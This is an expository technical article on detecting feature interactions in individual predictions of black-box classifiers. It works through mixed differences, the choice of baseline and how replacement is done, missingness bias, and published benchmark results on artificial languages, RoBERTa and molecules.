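# Detecting feature interactions in a single prediction by perturbing a black-box classifier

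## What it means for two features to interact in one prediction

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as film reviews into positive and negative. Many classifiers are neural networks with millions of learned numbers, and reading those numbers reveals little about why the network classified a particular review as negative. Some explanation methods therefore treat the classifier as a black box. An investigator changes the input, runs the classifier again and compares the outputs.

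The output to compare is usually a *logit*, the raw score a classifier computes for each class. Logits can be any number, and a last step converts them into probabilities between 0 and 1. With only two classes, a single logit z is enough, and the probability of the positive class is p = 1/(1 + e^−z), so a logit of 0 means a probability of 0.5. Equivalently, z = log(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds.

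A *feature* is a piece of the input that the investigator alters, such as a word or token in a text (a token is a word or word fragment, the unit in which language models process text), a patch of similar pixels in an image, or a column in a table. To find out what a feature does, one removes it. Most networks cannot process an input with a missing feature, so in practice one replaces the feature with something neutral. The full set of neutral replacements is the *baseline*. *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020), which introduced the detector ArchDetect, replaces words with underscores and pixels with zeros. The choice of baseline affects what a detector finds, but we take the baseline as given for now.

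Let x* be the input being explained and x′ the baseline. For any set S of features, v(S) is the classifier's output when the features in S keep their values from x* and the others take theirs from x′. So v of the full set is the output on the original input, and v(∅) is the output on the baseline. An input with p features has 2^p such versions, one for each choice of S, and the detectors discussed here use only the classifier's outputs on those versions.

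### Interaction as non-additivity

LIME and SHAP, the best-known methods for explaining single predictions, give each feature one score. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, points out that such methods divide any joint effect of two features between their separate scores, so two features with similar scores may play entirely different roles in the model.

Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, give the definition of a joint effect that later detectors build on. A function F has an interaction between two variables j and k when the change in F from altering j depends on the value of k. If there is no interaction, F splits into two parts:

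F(x) = g(x without j) + h(x without k)

Here g does not depend on variable j, and h does not depend on variable k. This split rules out an interaction because changing j changes only h, and h does not depend on k, so the size of the change doesn't either. A function that splits this way is *additive* in the two variables, and an interaction is any departure from additivity. The product 3x₁x₂ is the standard example, but an interaction does not require multiplication. Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021), in their survey *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, use sin(x₁ + x₂), which cannot be written as a function of x₁ plus a function of x₂.

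Interaction in this sense concerns how features behave inside the model, regardless of whether they are correlated in the data, as *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) stresses. In a review classifier, two words can contribute additively to the score or interact strongly, whether they appear together in thousands of reviews or almost none.

### From a derivative to four outputs

For a smooth function f of continuous variables, a standard test for interaction between x₁ and x₂ is whether the mixed partial derivative ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ is non-zero somewhere. If it is, the slope of f in the x₁ direction, ∂f/∂x₁, changes as x₂ changes. Friedman and Popescu's criterion is that the square of the mixed derivative, averaged over inputs, is greater than zero.

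Many modern networks use the ReLU function, which returns its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so their outputs consist of flat pieces joined at creases. The mixed derivative is zero on a flat piece and does not exist at a crease, which the survey by Tsang and colleagues lists as a theoretical problem with the derivative test. The test is also hard to apply to words, because a detector that either keeps or removes a word never tries anything in between.

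Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu therefore go back to the finite differences from which a derivative comes. Take an input with just two features. There are four versions of it:

- a, with both features present
- b, with only feature 2
- c, with only feature 1
- d, with neither

Let h₁ and h₂ be the distances between the original value and the baseline value of each feature. The slope in x₁ while feature 2 is present is roughly (f(a) − f(b))/h₁. The slope in x₁ while feature 2 is absent is roughly (f(c) − f(d))/h₁. Subtract the two slopes and divide by h₂, and the result is

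[(f(a) − f(b)) − (f(c) − f(d))] / (h₁h₂)

When the steps are small, this expression approximates the mixed derivative. Removing a word is a large step, so the approximation no longer holds, but the expression still has an exact meaning. Each feature takes only two values, and a straight line passes through any two points, so every additive function g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + constant equals some plane w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + constant on these four inputs. Three of the four outputs determine a plane, and the fourth differs from it by some amount δ, possibly zero. Substituting these outputs into the expression leaves only δ/(h₁h₂). The expression is therefore zero exactly when a plane fits all four points, meaning that the two features act additively on them.

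For features that are simply present or absent one can set h₁ = h₂ = 1, as Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu do for both text and images. What remains is the *mixed difference*. For features i and j, with the other features in some state S, it is

Δij(S) = v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)

The *context* is the set S of other features that stay in place. An input with only two features has only the empty context, while a longer input has more than one. Under the formal definition, features i and j interact if Δij(S) is nonzero in at least one context.

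The mixed difference describes a single prediction because it can change with the input. Take f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0). For the input (1, 1), the outputs with both features present, only x₁, only x₂, and neither are 2, 1, 1 and 0, so the mixed difference is 0. For the input (1, −1), the same four outputs are 0, 1, 0 and 0, so the mixed difference is −1. The function is not additive over the whole plane, but the four points used for the first input all lie where x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, and f is linear there. A mixed difference of zero therefore rules out an interaction only for that input and baseline.

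The test is a factorial experiment, a design from agriculture in which the researcher tries every combination of the treatments. The four versions a, b, c and d cover two treatments at two levels each. The survey by Tsang, Enouen and Liu traces the practice to John Lawes and Joseph Gilbert, who were using such designs at the Rothamsted research station in England by 1843. The statistician Ronald Fisher, who also worked there, made the general case for them in *The arrangement of field experiments* (1926). Testing one treatment at a time cannot reveal an interaction, because no plot receives both. A field trial needs repeated plots to estimate its error, but a trained classifier normally gives the same output for the same input, so four runs give the mixed difference exactly.

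### Detection and attribution

Suppose a sentiment classifier in which a positive logit means a positive review, and give it the phrase "not bad". All the outputs in this example and the next are illustrative inventions. With both words the logit is +1.0, with "bad" alone −2.0, with "not" alone −0.5, and with neither 0. Then

Δ = 1.0 − (−2.0) − (−0.5) + 0 = +3.5

Adding "not" to an empty input lowers the logit by 0.5, while adding it to "bad" raises the logit by 3.0. The interaction is the difference between these effects, 3.5. Comparing the effects of adding "bad" instead gives the same figure, because the mixed difference is symmetric in the two words. The words' separate effects sum to −2.5, and the classifier's output for "not bad" is 3.5 higher.

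Now take "bad, awful", with a logit of −3 for both words, −2 for "bad" alone, −2.5 for "awful" alone and 0 for neither:

Δ = −3 − (−2) − (−2.5) + 0 = +1.5

The mixed difference is positive even though the two words together lower the prediction. Each word alone already causes most of the drop, so their joint effect is −3, while their separate effects sum to −4.5. The mixed difference is therefore −3 − (−4.5) = +1.5. This is good evidence that the words do not act independently, but its sign does not show which way the pair pushes the prediction.

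*Detection* means finding which features interact and how strongly, while *attribution* means measuring how far a group of features pushes the prediction and in which direction. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu designed their method to keep the two separate. Their opening example is a review reading "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie", which a classifier correctly marked as negative. They compared three explainers on it, and only theirs gave negative scores to the top-ranked pairs. The other two were the Shapley–Taylor index, which is a relative of the mixed difference, and Integrated Hessians, which uses derivatives. Both base a pair's attribution on its non-additivity.

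Their own attribution score, *ArchAttribute*, is about as simple as it could be. For a group I of features,

φ(I) = v(I) − v(∅)

that is, the output with only the group in place, minus the output on the baseline. For "bad, awful" it gives −3 − 0 = −3, and for "not bad" it gives +1. It uses two of the four outputs where the mixed difference uses all of them, so neither number determines the other. If two words push the logit down by 2 each and by 4 together, Δ is 0 and φ is −4. If "not" did nothing alone and exactly cancelled a "bad" worth −2, Δ would be +2 and φ would be 0.

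Some experimental evidence supports the separation. Tsang and colleagues scored phrases for BERT, a language model they had trained further on sentiment, and compared the scores with human ratings of the same phrases in a standard collection of film-review sentences. For phrases in the top and bottom tenth of each method's scores, the correlation with the human ratings was 0.836 for ArchAttribute, 0.286 for the Shapley–Taylor index and −0.018 for the Shapley interaction index, a signed average of mixed differences. The gap is not very surprising, since the human ratings record whether a phrase is positive or negative, which ArchAttribute measures and the other two do not. The result is a good reason not to read mixed differences as sentiment, but it has no bearing on how well they detect interactions.

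ArchAttribute still needs a detector to find the interacting groups first. In the invented example, scoring "not" and "bad" separately gives −0.5 and −2.0, a total of −2.5, although the full phrase moved the logit by +1.0. Scoring them as one group gives the correct total. In general, the ArchAttribute scores add up to v(all features) − v(∅) when the features fall into separate groups that don't interact with each other. The score also deliberately leaves out the features outside the group. In "not very bad", the attribution of "very bad" comes from running the classifier on "_ very bad", so it would presumably be negative however the classifier scores the whole phrase.

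The sign and size of a mixed difference do not determine what kind of joint effect produced it. Oh gives two cases with identical values. In one, the output is 1 if either of two inputs is above 0.5, and both are. In the other, the output is 1 only if both inputs are above 0.5, and just one is. Oh removes a feature by averaging over random values between 0 and 1, so the mixed differences are 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 and 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25, both equal to −0.25. In the OR case each feature makes the other unnecessary, while in the AND case the low feature prevents the high one from having an effect. Oh trained three kinds of model on functions like these and tried to identify the mechanism from the features' own Shapley scores and the pair's interaction score, but this never distinguished the two situations. Labels that also used what the remaining features achieve without the one in question were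 correct in about three quarters of cases.

### Logits or probabilities

So far the output has been a logit. Switching to probabilities can create an interaction where there was none. Take two features that each add 2 to the logit:

| Features present | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.500 |
| Only i | 2 | 0.881 |
| Only j | 2 | 0.881 |
| Both | 4 | 0.982 |
| Mixed difference | 0 | −0.28 |

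The features are additive on the logit scale. On the probability scale, the second feature adds less because the first has already brought the probability close to 1, so the mixed difference is about −0.28. Conversely, probabilities of 0.5, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9 are additive, but the matching logits have a mixed difference of about +0.50. The two scales can also give opposite signs. If the 4 in the table is changed to 4.5, the mixed difference is +0.5 in logits and about −0.27 in probabilities.

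In logistic regression, two features can interact on the probability scale even when they don't on the logit scale. Suppose the logit is a weighted sum β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, with no product term. If g converts logits to probabilities, the mixed derivative of the probability is g″(β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂)β₁β₂, as *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) derives, and this is generally not zero. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026), which deals with a quite different class of statistical models, calls an interaction "mechanical" if it arises purely from the curvature of such a function. *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) defines the absence of interaction separately for each output scale.

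The choice of output matters when comparing studies. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu use a class logit, whereas Oh explains the predicted probability, so a pair that interacts strongly in one setting may not in the other. The logit seems the better default for detection, because probabilities are bounded and almost any two features that push a confident prediction the same way will appear to interact on that scale. Probabilities make sense if the question is about the number a user sees. Logits can also mislead when there are many classes, because adding the same amount to every class's logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A mixed difference in one class's logit may therefore correspond to no change in the prediction.

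### Groups of three or more

The definition extends directly. A group of features interacts when no one can write the output as a sum of functions, one for each member of the group, with each function leaving out its own member. For three features, the absence of a three-way interaction means

f(x) = f₁(x without 1) + f₂(x without 2) + f₃(x without 3)

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) gives a matching test on outputs. It defines the pure interaction of a group as the sum of v over all the group's subsets, with alternating signs. For three features, this is v(123) − v(12) − v(13) − v(23) + v(1) + v(2) + v(3) − v(∅). This sum, called the group's *Möbius coefficient*, is the part of the output that appears only when every member is present. For a pair, it is the mixed difference in the empty context.

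If a group interacts, so does every smaller group inside it, down to the pairs. Suppose features 1 and 2 did not interact. Then f would be a sum of one function without 1 and another without 2, and adding a third function equal to zero would put it in the form above, so 1, 2 and 3 could not interact. In an image example adapted from Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, the output for "cat" is 1 when ear, nose and fur are all visible and 0 otherwise. The Möbius coefficient of the three is 1. For ear and nose, the mixed difference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 when the fur is visible and 0 when it is removed. A detector that tested the pair only with the fur removed would miss the interaction.

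Three features can interact in pairs without a three-way interaction. For example, with features coded 1 for present and 0 for absent, every pair interacts in the function x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃. The function outputs 3 when all three features are present, 1 when two are present and 0 otherwise, so the alternating sum that measures the three-way interaction is 3 − 3 + 0 − 0 = 0.

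## What stands in for a removed feature

Computing a mixed difference requires replacing the removed features with something. So far we have used values from a fixed baseline x′. Other replacements give different value functions v, so a pair of features that interacts under one may be additive under another. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of explanation methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) consider the value function often the most important choice in methods based on Shapley values.

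### Fixed, independent and conditional replacements

A *fixed* baseline replaces each removed feature with one neutral value. In text, that value may be an underscore, a padding token (filler that brings short texts up to a common length), a mask token (which models such as BERT learn to fill in during training), or a row of zeros in place of the word's *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents the word in the network. In images, it may be black, grey, random noise or a blurred copy of the region. A fixed baseline tests what the model would output if the feature had this particular value. It requires one run per set S, so a mixed difference takes four runs.

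An investigator can also delete a word without replacing it. Jumelet (2024) points out in *Finding Structure in Language Models* that the result may be ungrammatical. For example, deleting "is" from "This movie is great" leaves "This movie great".

Instead of one neutral value, the investigator can draw replacements from data, without regard to the features that remain, and average the outputs:

v(S) = average over draws x′ of f(x* on S, x′ elsewhere)

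*Marginal* replacement, also called *interventional* replacement, averages the model's output over draws in which the removed features take values typical of the data and the rest stay as they are. With 100 draws, a mixed difference takes 400 model runs. For each draw, the investigator can sample each removed feature separately or copy all the missing values from one real example, which at least keeps them consistent with each other.

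*Conditional* replacement draws the missing features from their distribution given the features that remain:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X agrees with x* on S]

Conditional replacement gives the output one would expect from knowing only the features in S. It needs as many runs as marginal replacement, plus an estimate of how the missing features are distributed for each of the 2^p choices of S. For text, a language model can supply plausible fillers, but its mistakes become part of the explanation. Sarpong and Commey note that marginal and conditional replacement agree only when the features are independent in the data.

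With either kind of sampling, one can average the outputs before computing a score, or compute a score for each draw and average the scores. The order makes no difference for the Shapley interaction index (SII), because it is a weighted sum of outputs. It does matter for ArchDetect, which squares its mixed differences. If two equally likely baselines give mixed differences of +1 and −1, averaging the outputs first gives a score of 0, while averaging the squares gives 1.

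### A feature that equals its baseline

Take the product f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), the output is 1 when both features are present and 0 in the other three versions, so Δ = 1. With the baseline (1, 0), the output is 1 with both features, 0 with only feature 1, 1 with only feature 2 and 0 with neither:

Δ = 1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 0

For this function, the mixed difference is (x₁* − x₁′)(x₂* − x₂′). A baseline of (−1, −1) gives 4, and a baseline of (2, 0) gives −1. Since the function and the input are fixed, the baseline alone determines whether the interaction is positive, negative or absent.

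If feature i has the same value in the input and in the baseline, removing it changes nothing, so v(S with i) = v(S) for every S. The four terms of the mixed difference then cancel in every context and for every partner feature. A detector that works from v therefore can't find any interaction involving i, however much the model relies on i.

Suppose a classifier recognises a penguin by a black back next to a white belly. With a black baseline, such as the zero-valued pixels that Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu used, "removing" the back doesn't change the picture, so the mixed difference for back and belly is zero. A white baseline also misses the interaction, because replacing the belly with white changes nothing. A grey baseline could detect it. This problem is common in medical scans. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, note that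 some of the brain-scan patches they blacked out were already black. The same problem occurs in tables when the column average replaces a missing value, since a patient of exactly average age cannot show an interaction with age.

Random draws reduce the problem, because only some of them match the input, but they don't remove it. If the investigator draws the two missing values independently in the product example, the average mixed difference is (x₁* − mean of x₁)(x₂* − mean of x₂). This is zero whenever either feature's input value equals its mean, even if no single draw equals the input.

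### Reacting to the mask

When a black square replaces part of an image, the network processes the square like any other part. Few of its training images contained black squares, so its output may be erratic. A detector may then measure the effect of the square instead of the effect of removing the feature.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured this effect by comparing two networks on photographs from ImageNet, a standard labelled collection. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image and needs a complete grid of pixels, so they removed patches by blacking them out. ViT-S is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and processes them as tokens, so they could drop the tokens of the removed patches.

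As more black patches covered an image, ResNet-50's predictions drifted towards a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. It classified a flatworm with random patches missing as a crossword puzzle, which the masking pattern resembles. Once a quarter of the image was black, its predictions were largely unrelated to the picture. The transformer mostly kept its original prediction or moved to a related class. Jain and colleagues also ran the explanation method LIME on both networks with eight baseline colours. For ResNet-50, the most important regions under different colours agreed hardly more than randomly chosen regions would have.

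They did not test interactions, but some arithmetic shows how the same bias can create them. Suppose a classifier's logit is perfectly additive in the patches except for an extra term g(m), which depends only on the number m of black patches. The additive parts cancel, and in a context with m other patches already missing,

Δ = g(m) − 2g(m + 1) + g(m + 2)

If each black patch lowers the logit by the same amount, this is zero, and masking adds no interaction. Any curvature in g gives every pair an interaction. For example, if the network tolerates one black patch but loses 3 logits as soon as there are two, then every pair in an otherwise intact image has Δ = 0 − 0 − 3 = −3. The ranking of pairs might not change, because all of them shift equally. In a real network, the reaction probably also depends on where the patches are, as the crossword suggests, and that would affect the ranking too.

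Transformers are subject to the bias that removing features can introduce. Sridhar and colleagues trained one to detect brain tumours, and it switched from "tumor" to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant patches and left the tumour in full view. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) describes dropping tokens as free of this bias. Sridhar and colleagues also tested attention masks in a vision transformer and in the language model Llama 3.1, and the built-in missing-value handling of XGBoost, a program that combines many decision trees. These methods often left more bias than the team's own, much simpler correction, and on two medical tables XGBoost's handling made the bias worse.

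Sridhar and colleagues' correction, MCal, leaves the classifier unchanged and adjusts its logits z to Wz + b. They fit W and b so that the adjusted predictions on masked inputs match the original predictions on the clean ones. This works with a black box that returns logits, and it improved the single-feature scores from LIME and SHAP on the brain scans. It is less clear whether it would help an interaction detector. In a mixed difference, b is added twice and subtracted twice, so it cancels, and W only recombines the mixed differences of the separate classes. If g(m) distorts the logits nonlinearly, one fixed correction usually can't undo the distortion. They also fitted a separate correction for each share of removed features, which could in principle do so, but a mixed difference whose four inputs use two different corrections might gain a new artificial interaction.

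Another option is to retrain the model. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with random halves of the patches blacked out, which mitigated the bias. But the retrained network is a different model, and its interactions may differ from those of the network being explained.

### The price of plausible inputs

Conditional replacement addresses the off-distribution objection because, in principle, it only produces inputs that could occur. But it can give credit to a feature the model ignores if that feature is correlated with one the model uses. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) gives a simple example, f(X₁, X₂) = X₁, where X₁ and X₂ are correlated. Conditional replacement gives X₂ a non-zero Shapley value, while marginal replacement gives it zero.

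Interactions have the same problem. Let both features be 0 or 1 with equal probability, let them always be equal, and explain the input (1, 1):

| Features kept | Marginal v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed difference | 0 | −0.5 |

Under conditional replacement, X₂ = 1 implies X₁ = 1, so keeping either feature is enough to determine the output. The detector therefore reports an interaction of −0.5 between a feature that the function uses and one that it ignores. This value reflects the features' redundancy in the data, not an interaction in the function. *InstaSHAP* (2025) accordingly separates synergistic from redundant interactions when inputs are correlated.

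Marginal replacement can combine feature values that never occur together. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) mentions that some of these combinations may be physically impossible, and reports a proposal to choose the method by purpose, using marginal replacement to be "true to the model" and conditional replacement to be "true to the data". For finding out what a classifier does with its inputs, the case for marginal replacement is stronger. But that case assumes that the classifier's outputs on unrealistic inputs are meaningful, and the evidence on missingness bias gives reason to doubt this.

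Plausible replacements also add content of their own, which can change the prediction. In *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025), a BERT classifier rated the review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. It gave a variant ending in "brief" a 0.03 probability of being negative, which rose to 0.51 when conditional sampling replaced "plot" with "practice". Shapley values computed with either random or conditional sampling often ranked "plot" and "but" differently from a reference ranking, which Lu chose by testing several candidates.

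Lu proposes uninformative replacements, meaning words for which the probability of each class given the word equals the overall probability of that class. A word can meet this condition and still interact strongly with other words. "Not" by itself reveals little about whether a review is positive, but it can reverse the meaning of the word that follows. Lu acknowledges that the condition is necessary but not sufficient.

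### Testing baselines on languages with known rules

With film reviews and photographs, nobody knows for certain which interactions a classifier uses, so it is hard to tell a good baseline from a bad one. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, avoided this problem by using artificial languages whose rules they wrote. They trained small networks to distinguish well-formed strings from strings with a corrupted symbol until the networks made no errors on training or test strings. Such a network has presumably learned the rule, so symbols that the rule links ought to interact. The reported results are for single-layer LSTMs with 20 units, which process a string one symbol at a time. Transformers gave similar results.

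Their metric is the *average relative rank*. For a symbol i whose true partner is j, they rank i's interaction scores with the other symbols and see where j comes. With N symbols in the string and I the set of true pairs,

ARR = (1/|I|) × Σ R(Γᵢ)ⱼ / (N − 1)

where R(Γᵢ)ⱼ is the rank of j among i's scores. A value of 1 means that the true partner always has the highest score, and random scores give about 0.5.

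SII and the Shapley–Taylor index (STII) were compared with several other methods. Group ablation is the drop in output when both features of a pair are removed, v(all) − v(all except i and j). Integrated Hessians adds up second derivatives along a path from the baseline to the input. A further set of scores needs separate discussion. It is labelled Archipelago, after the framework that includes ArchDetect and ArchAttribute.

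In the identity-rule language, a string is well-formed if its first two symbols are the same. There are three symbols, and whatever follows the first two is random. The study used 1,000 strings of up to 20 symbols, and corrupted them by changing one of the first two. The average relative ranks were:

| Baseline | Group ablation | Archipelago | SII | STII | Integrated Hessians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
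| Zeros | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Drawn from well-formed strings | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Drawn from corrupted strings | 0.53 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.31 |

The plain second derivative, which needs no baseline, scored 0.93 and beat everything that used zeros.

A short calculation shows why SII and STII do so well with sampled strings. Suppose the output is 1 for a well-formed string and 0 otherwise, and the input begins with "aa". For the first two symbols, a well-formed baseline beginning with "bb" gives a mixed difference of 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2, and a corrupted one beginning with "bc" gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. If the baseline has an "a" in either place, the blind spot makes the result 0. This happens for about a third of the well-formed baselines and two thirds of the corrupted ones. The average is still positive, while the mixed difference for all other pairs is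 exactly zero.

The other main test was Dyck-2, the language of properly nested brackets of two types. "([])" is well-formed and "([)]" is not. The study used 15,000 strings of up to 20 brackets, nested at most four deep, and corrupted a string by changing one bracket. It added a *swap* baseline that replaces every bracket with the other type, so that "([])" becomes "[()]". It also sampled missing brackets one at a time by their overall frequency, jointly from training strings, and conditionally on the brackets still in place:

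| Baseline | Group ablation | Archipelago | SII | STII | Integrated Hessians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.684 | 0.466 | 0.555 | 0.583 | 0.591 |
| Swap | 1.000 | 0.528 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.837 |
| Well-formed strings | 0.916 | 0.250 | 0.921 | 0.876 | 0.723 |
| Corrupted strings | 0.884 | 0.554 | 0.895 | 0.820 | 0.665 |
| One at a time | 0.822 | – | 0.876 | 0.881 | – |
| Joint | 0.938 | – | 0.923 | 0.952 | – |
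| Conditional | 0.956 | – | 0.989 | 0.991 | – |

When zeros replace the removed features, SII is barely better than chance at finding matching brackets. With the swap, it makes no mistakes on the same networks and strings. The swap avoids both problems described above because it differs from the input at every position and is a well-formed string. But designing it requires knowing the grammar, and it has no obvious equivalent for English.

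Conditional sampling comes close and requires only data, but it had two advantages here that it usually lacks. First, the languages were small enough for Jumelet and Zuidema to generate every string up to a certain length and sample from those that matched the features they kept. Second, the brackets that correlate in the data are exactly the ones that the rule links, so any correlation that leaks into the scores points to the right pair, whereas with f = X₁ it pointed to the wrong one.

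Results were similar for a third language, palindromes. SII scored 0.472 with zeros and 0.933 with a swap, and it got a perfect score with conditional sampling, joint sampling and well-formed baseline strings.

### The Archipelago scores

The mostly low Archipelago scores are only weak evidence against ArchDetect. Jumelet and Zuidema describe Archipelago as a detection phase that sorts features into groups, followed by a score for each group. They define that score with the ArchAttribute formula, which is the output with only the group kept minus the output on the baseline. That formula does not measure non-additivity, as the "bad, awful" example showed.

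ArchAttribute and ArchDetect can disagree, as they do for the string "([])" with its swap baseline "[()]". Suppose again that the output is 1 for well-formed strings and 0 for others. Keeping only the outer brackets gives "(())", which is well-formed, as is the baseline, so ArchAttribute for this matching pair is 1 − 1 = 0. The pair's mixed difference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2, whether the other brackets are kept or swapped. For two brackets that don't match, such as the first two, it is 1 in both cases. ArchDetect averages the squares over only these two contexts, which gives 4 for the matching pair and 1 for the other, so it would rank the matching pair first on this idealised classifier.

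That is a calculation, not an experiment, and calculations like it don't explain all of the study's rankings. Removing a matching pair under the swap also leaves a well-formed string, so group ablation should give the pair a drop of about zero, yet group ablation scores a perfect 1.000 in the table. Poor grouping by ArchDetect in the detection phase may also have contributed to the low scores. SII and STII also use mixed differences, and their weak results with zeros are a reason for caution about any detector that combines mixed differences with a zero baseline.

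### A larger language model

Jumelet and Zuidema then studied English sentences, using RoBERTa, a language model closely related to BERT, trained further to judge whether sentences are linguistically acceptable. They kept only sentences of at most 14 tokens, because exact SII and STII scores need the model's output for every subset of tokens, and a 14-token sentence has 16,384 subsets. After they also removed sentences with split words, about 60% of the validation set remained.

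There is no known rule to recover here, so they compared the interactions with an automatic grammatical analysis that links each word to the word it depends on. For example, "sugar" depends on "mixed" in "I mixed the sugar". The metric was again the average relative rank, now of each word's interaction with the word it depends on. They left out Archipelago because it puts each feature in one group, whereas several words can depend on the same word.

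| Baseline | Group ablation | SII | STII | Integrated Hessians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.702 | 0.746 | 0.741 | 0.577 |
| Padding token | 0.757 | 0.668 | 0.708 | 0.516 |
| One word at a time | 0.518 | 0.714 | 0.704 | – |
| Joint | 0.491 | 0.696 | 0.658 | – |

The zero baseline worked best for three of the four methods on this task, though it had been close to useless on brackets. Jumelet and Zuidema infer that a vector of zeros is more neutral among RoBERTa's embeddings than among those of the small networks. They did not try conditional sampling here.

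These figures are less trustworthy than the ones for brackets because they measure agreement with a grammar, and a classifier could judge acceptability well through other interactions. Agreement also fell as sentences got longer (a rank correlation of −0.38 for group ablation with padding tokens) and was only weakly related (0.14) to the model's own verdict on the sentence. Still, the reversal is a strong reason to recheck a baseline before using it on another model. A method's success on a small, fully understood task may not predict how it does on a large one, which the study calls the Attribution Generalisation problem.

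### Baselines for molecules

More recently, in *TN-SHAP-G*, Heidari and Rabusseau (2026) tested how hard interactions are to estimate under different baselines. They explained a network that classifies molecules as mutagenic or not, with the atoms as features. Their method runs the network on a sample of altered molecules, uses the outputs to train a substitute model that takes less compute to run, and computes Shapley values and SII scores from the substitute. For molecules of at most 20 atoms, they could also compute the exact scores by running the network on every subset of atoms. They did this on 30 molecules for each of three baselines for a missing atom: the average of the atoms' features, all zeros, and all ones.

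| Baseline | Similarity to exact Shapley values | Similarity to exact SII | Fit to unseen outputs (R²) | Spread of outputs (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.997 | 0.868 | 0.953 | 0.20 |
| Zeros | 0.976 | 0.878 | 0.919 | 0.24 |
| Ones | 0.998 | 0.719 | 0.991 | 6.45 |

Similarity here is the cosine between two lists of scores, which is 1 when the lists are proportional. Each comparison is between the substitute and the exact scores under the same baseline, so the figures show that the method recovers single-atom values about equally well under all three baselines. Heidari and Rabusseau conclude that the single-atom values are robust to the choice of baseline, but an atom could still have quite different values under zeros and under ones.

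Pairwise scores were harder to recover in every case, and hardest when ones replaced the removed features. The network's outputs then varied about 30 times as much as when the average was used, yet the substitute model fit them best. A close fit to the outputs can evidently hide considerable errors in the interactions, since a mixed difference is often a small remainder after larger effects cancel.

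Heidari and Rabusseau also compared replacing an atom's features with deleting the atom and its bonds, on 15 molecules of at most 14 atoms. The similarity for pairs was 0.991 with replacement and 0.886 with deletion. They attribute the difference to deletion changing the paths along which the network passes information between atoms.

Running a detector under several baselines multiplies its compute only by the number of baselines. A pair that ranks high under zeros, a padding token and sampled words is a safer finding than one that ranks high under just one of them. If a pair doesn't rank high under one baseline, that is weak evidence against an interaction, since the baseline may happen to match the input at one of the two features.

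## The state of the other features

When a detector tests a pair of features, the mixed difference can depend as strongly on which other features stay in place as on the baseline values that replace removed features. In an input with n features, any subset S of the other n − 2 can serve as the context, so Δij(S) takes up to 2^(n−2) different values for one pair. A 14-token sentence has 4,096 contexts per pair, and an image cut into 40 regions has about 275 billion.

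Take "very" and "good" in the phrase "not very good", again with invented logits:

| Words kept | "not" removed | "not" kept |
|---|---|---|
| "very" and "good" | 3.0 | −2.0 |
| Only "good" | 2.0 | −1.5 |
| Only "very" | 0 | −0.5 |
| Neither | 0 | −0.5 |
| Mixed difference | +1.0 | −0.5 |

"Very" makes "good" more positive and "not good" more negative, so the sign of the interaction depends on whether "not" is there.

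The gap between the two columns, −1.5, is the Möbius coefficient of the three words. More generally, Δij(S) is the sum of the Möbius coefficients of every group made up of i, j and any subset of S. The context therefore matters only if the pair belongs to a larger interacting group. If a model has no interactions beyond pairwise ones, every context gives the same mixed difference, so four runs are enough.

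### Signed and squared averages

A detector has to reduce these values to one score per pair of features. Its designer decides which contexts to include and whether to average the mixed differences with their signs or square them before averaging.

The three-feature parity function f = x₁x₂x₃, where each feature is +1 or −1, is the standard warning about signs. Let the input be (1, 1, 1) and the baseline (−1, −1, −1). With feature 3 removed, x₃ = −1 and

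Δ₁₂ = −1 − 1 − 1 + (−1) = −4

With feature 3 kept, x₃ = +1 and

Δ₁₂ = 1 − (−1) − (−1) + 1 = +4

If both contexts have equal weight, the signed mean is 0 and the mean square is 16. The function is symmetric, so the other two pairs give the same result. A detector that ranks pairs by the signed mean would find no pairwise interaction, even though the function consists entirely of interaction.

The mean square of Δ equals the square of its signed mean plus its variance across contexts. For "very" and "good", that is 0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625. The signed mean leaves out the variance, which is the part that comes from the context.

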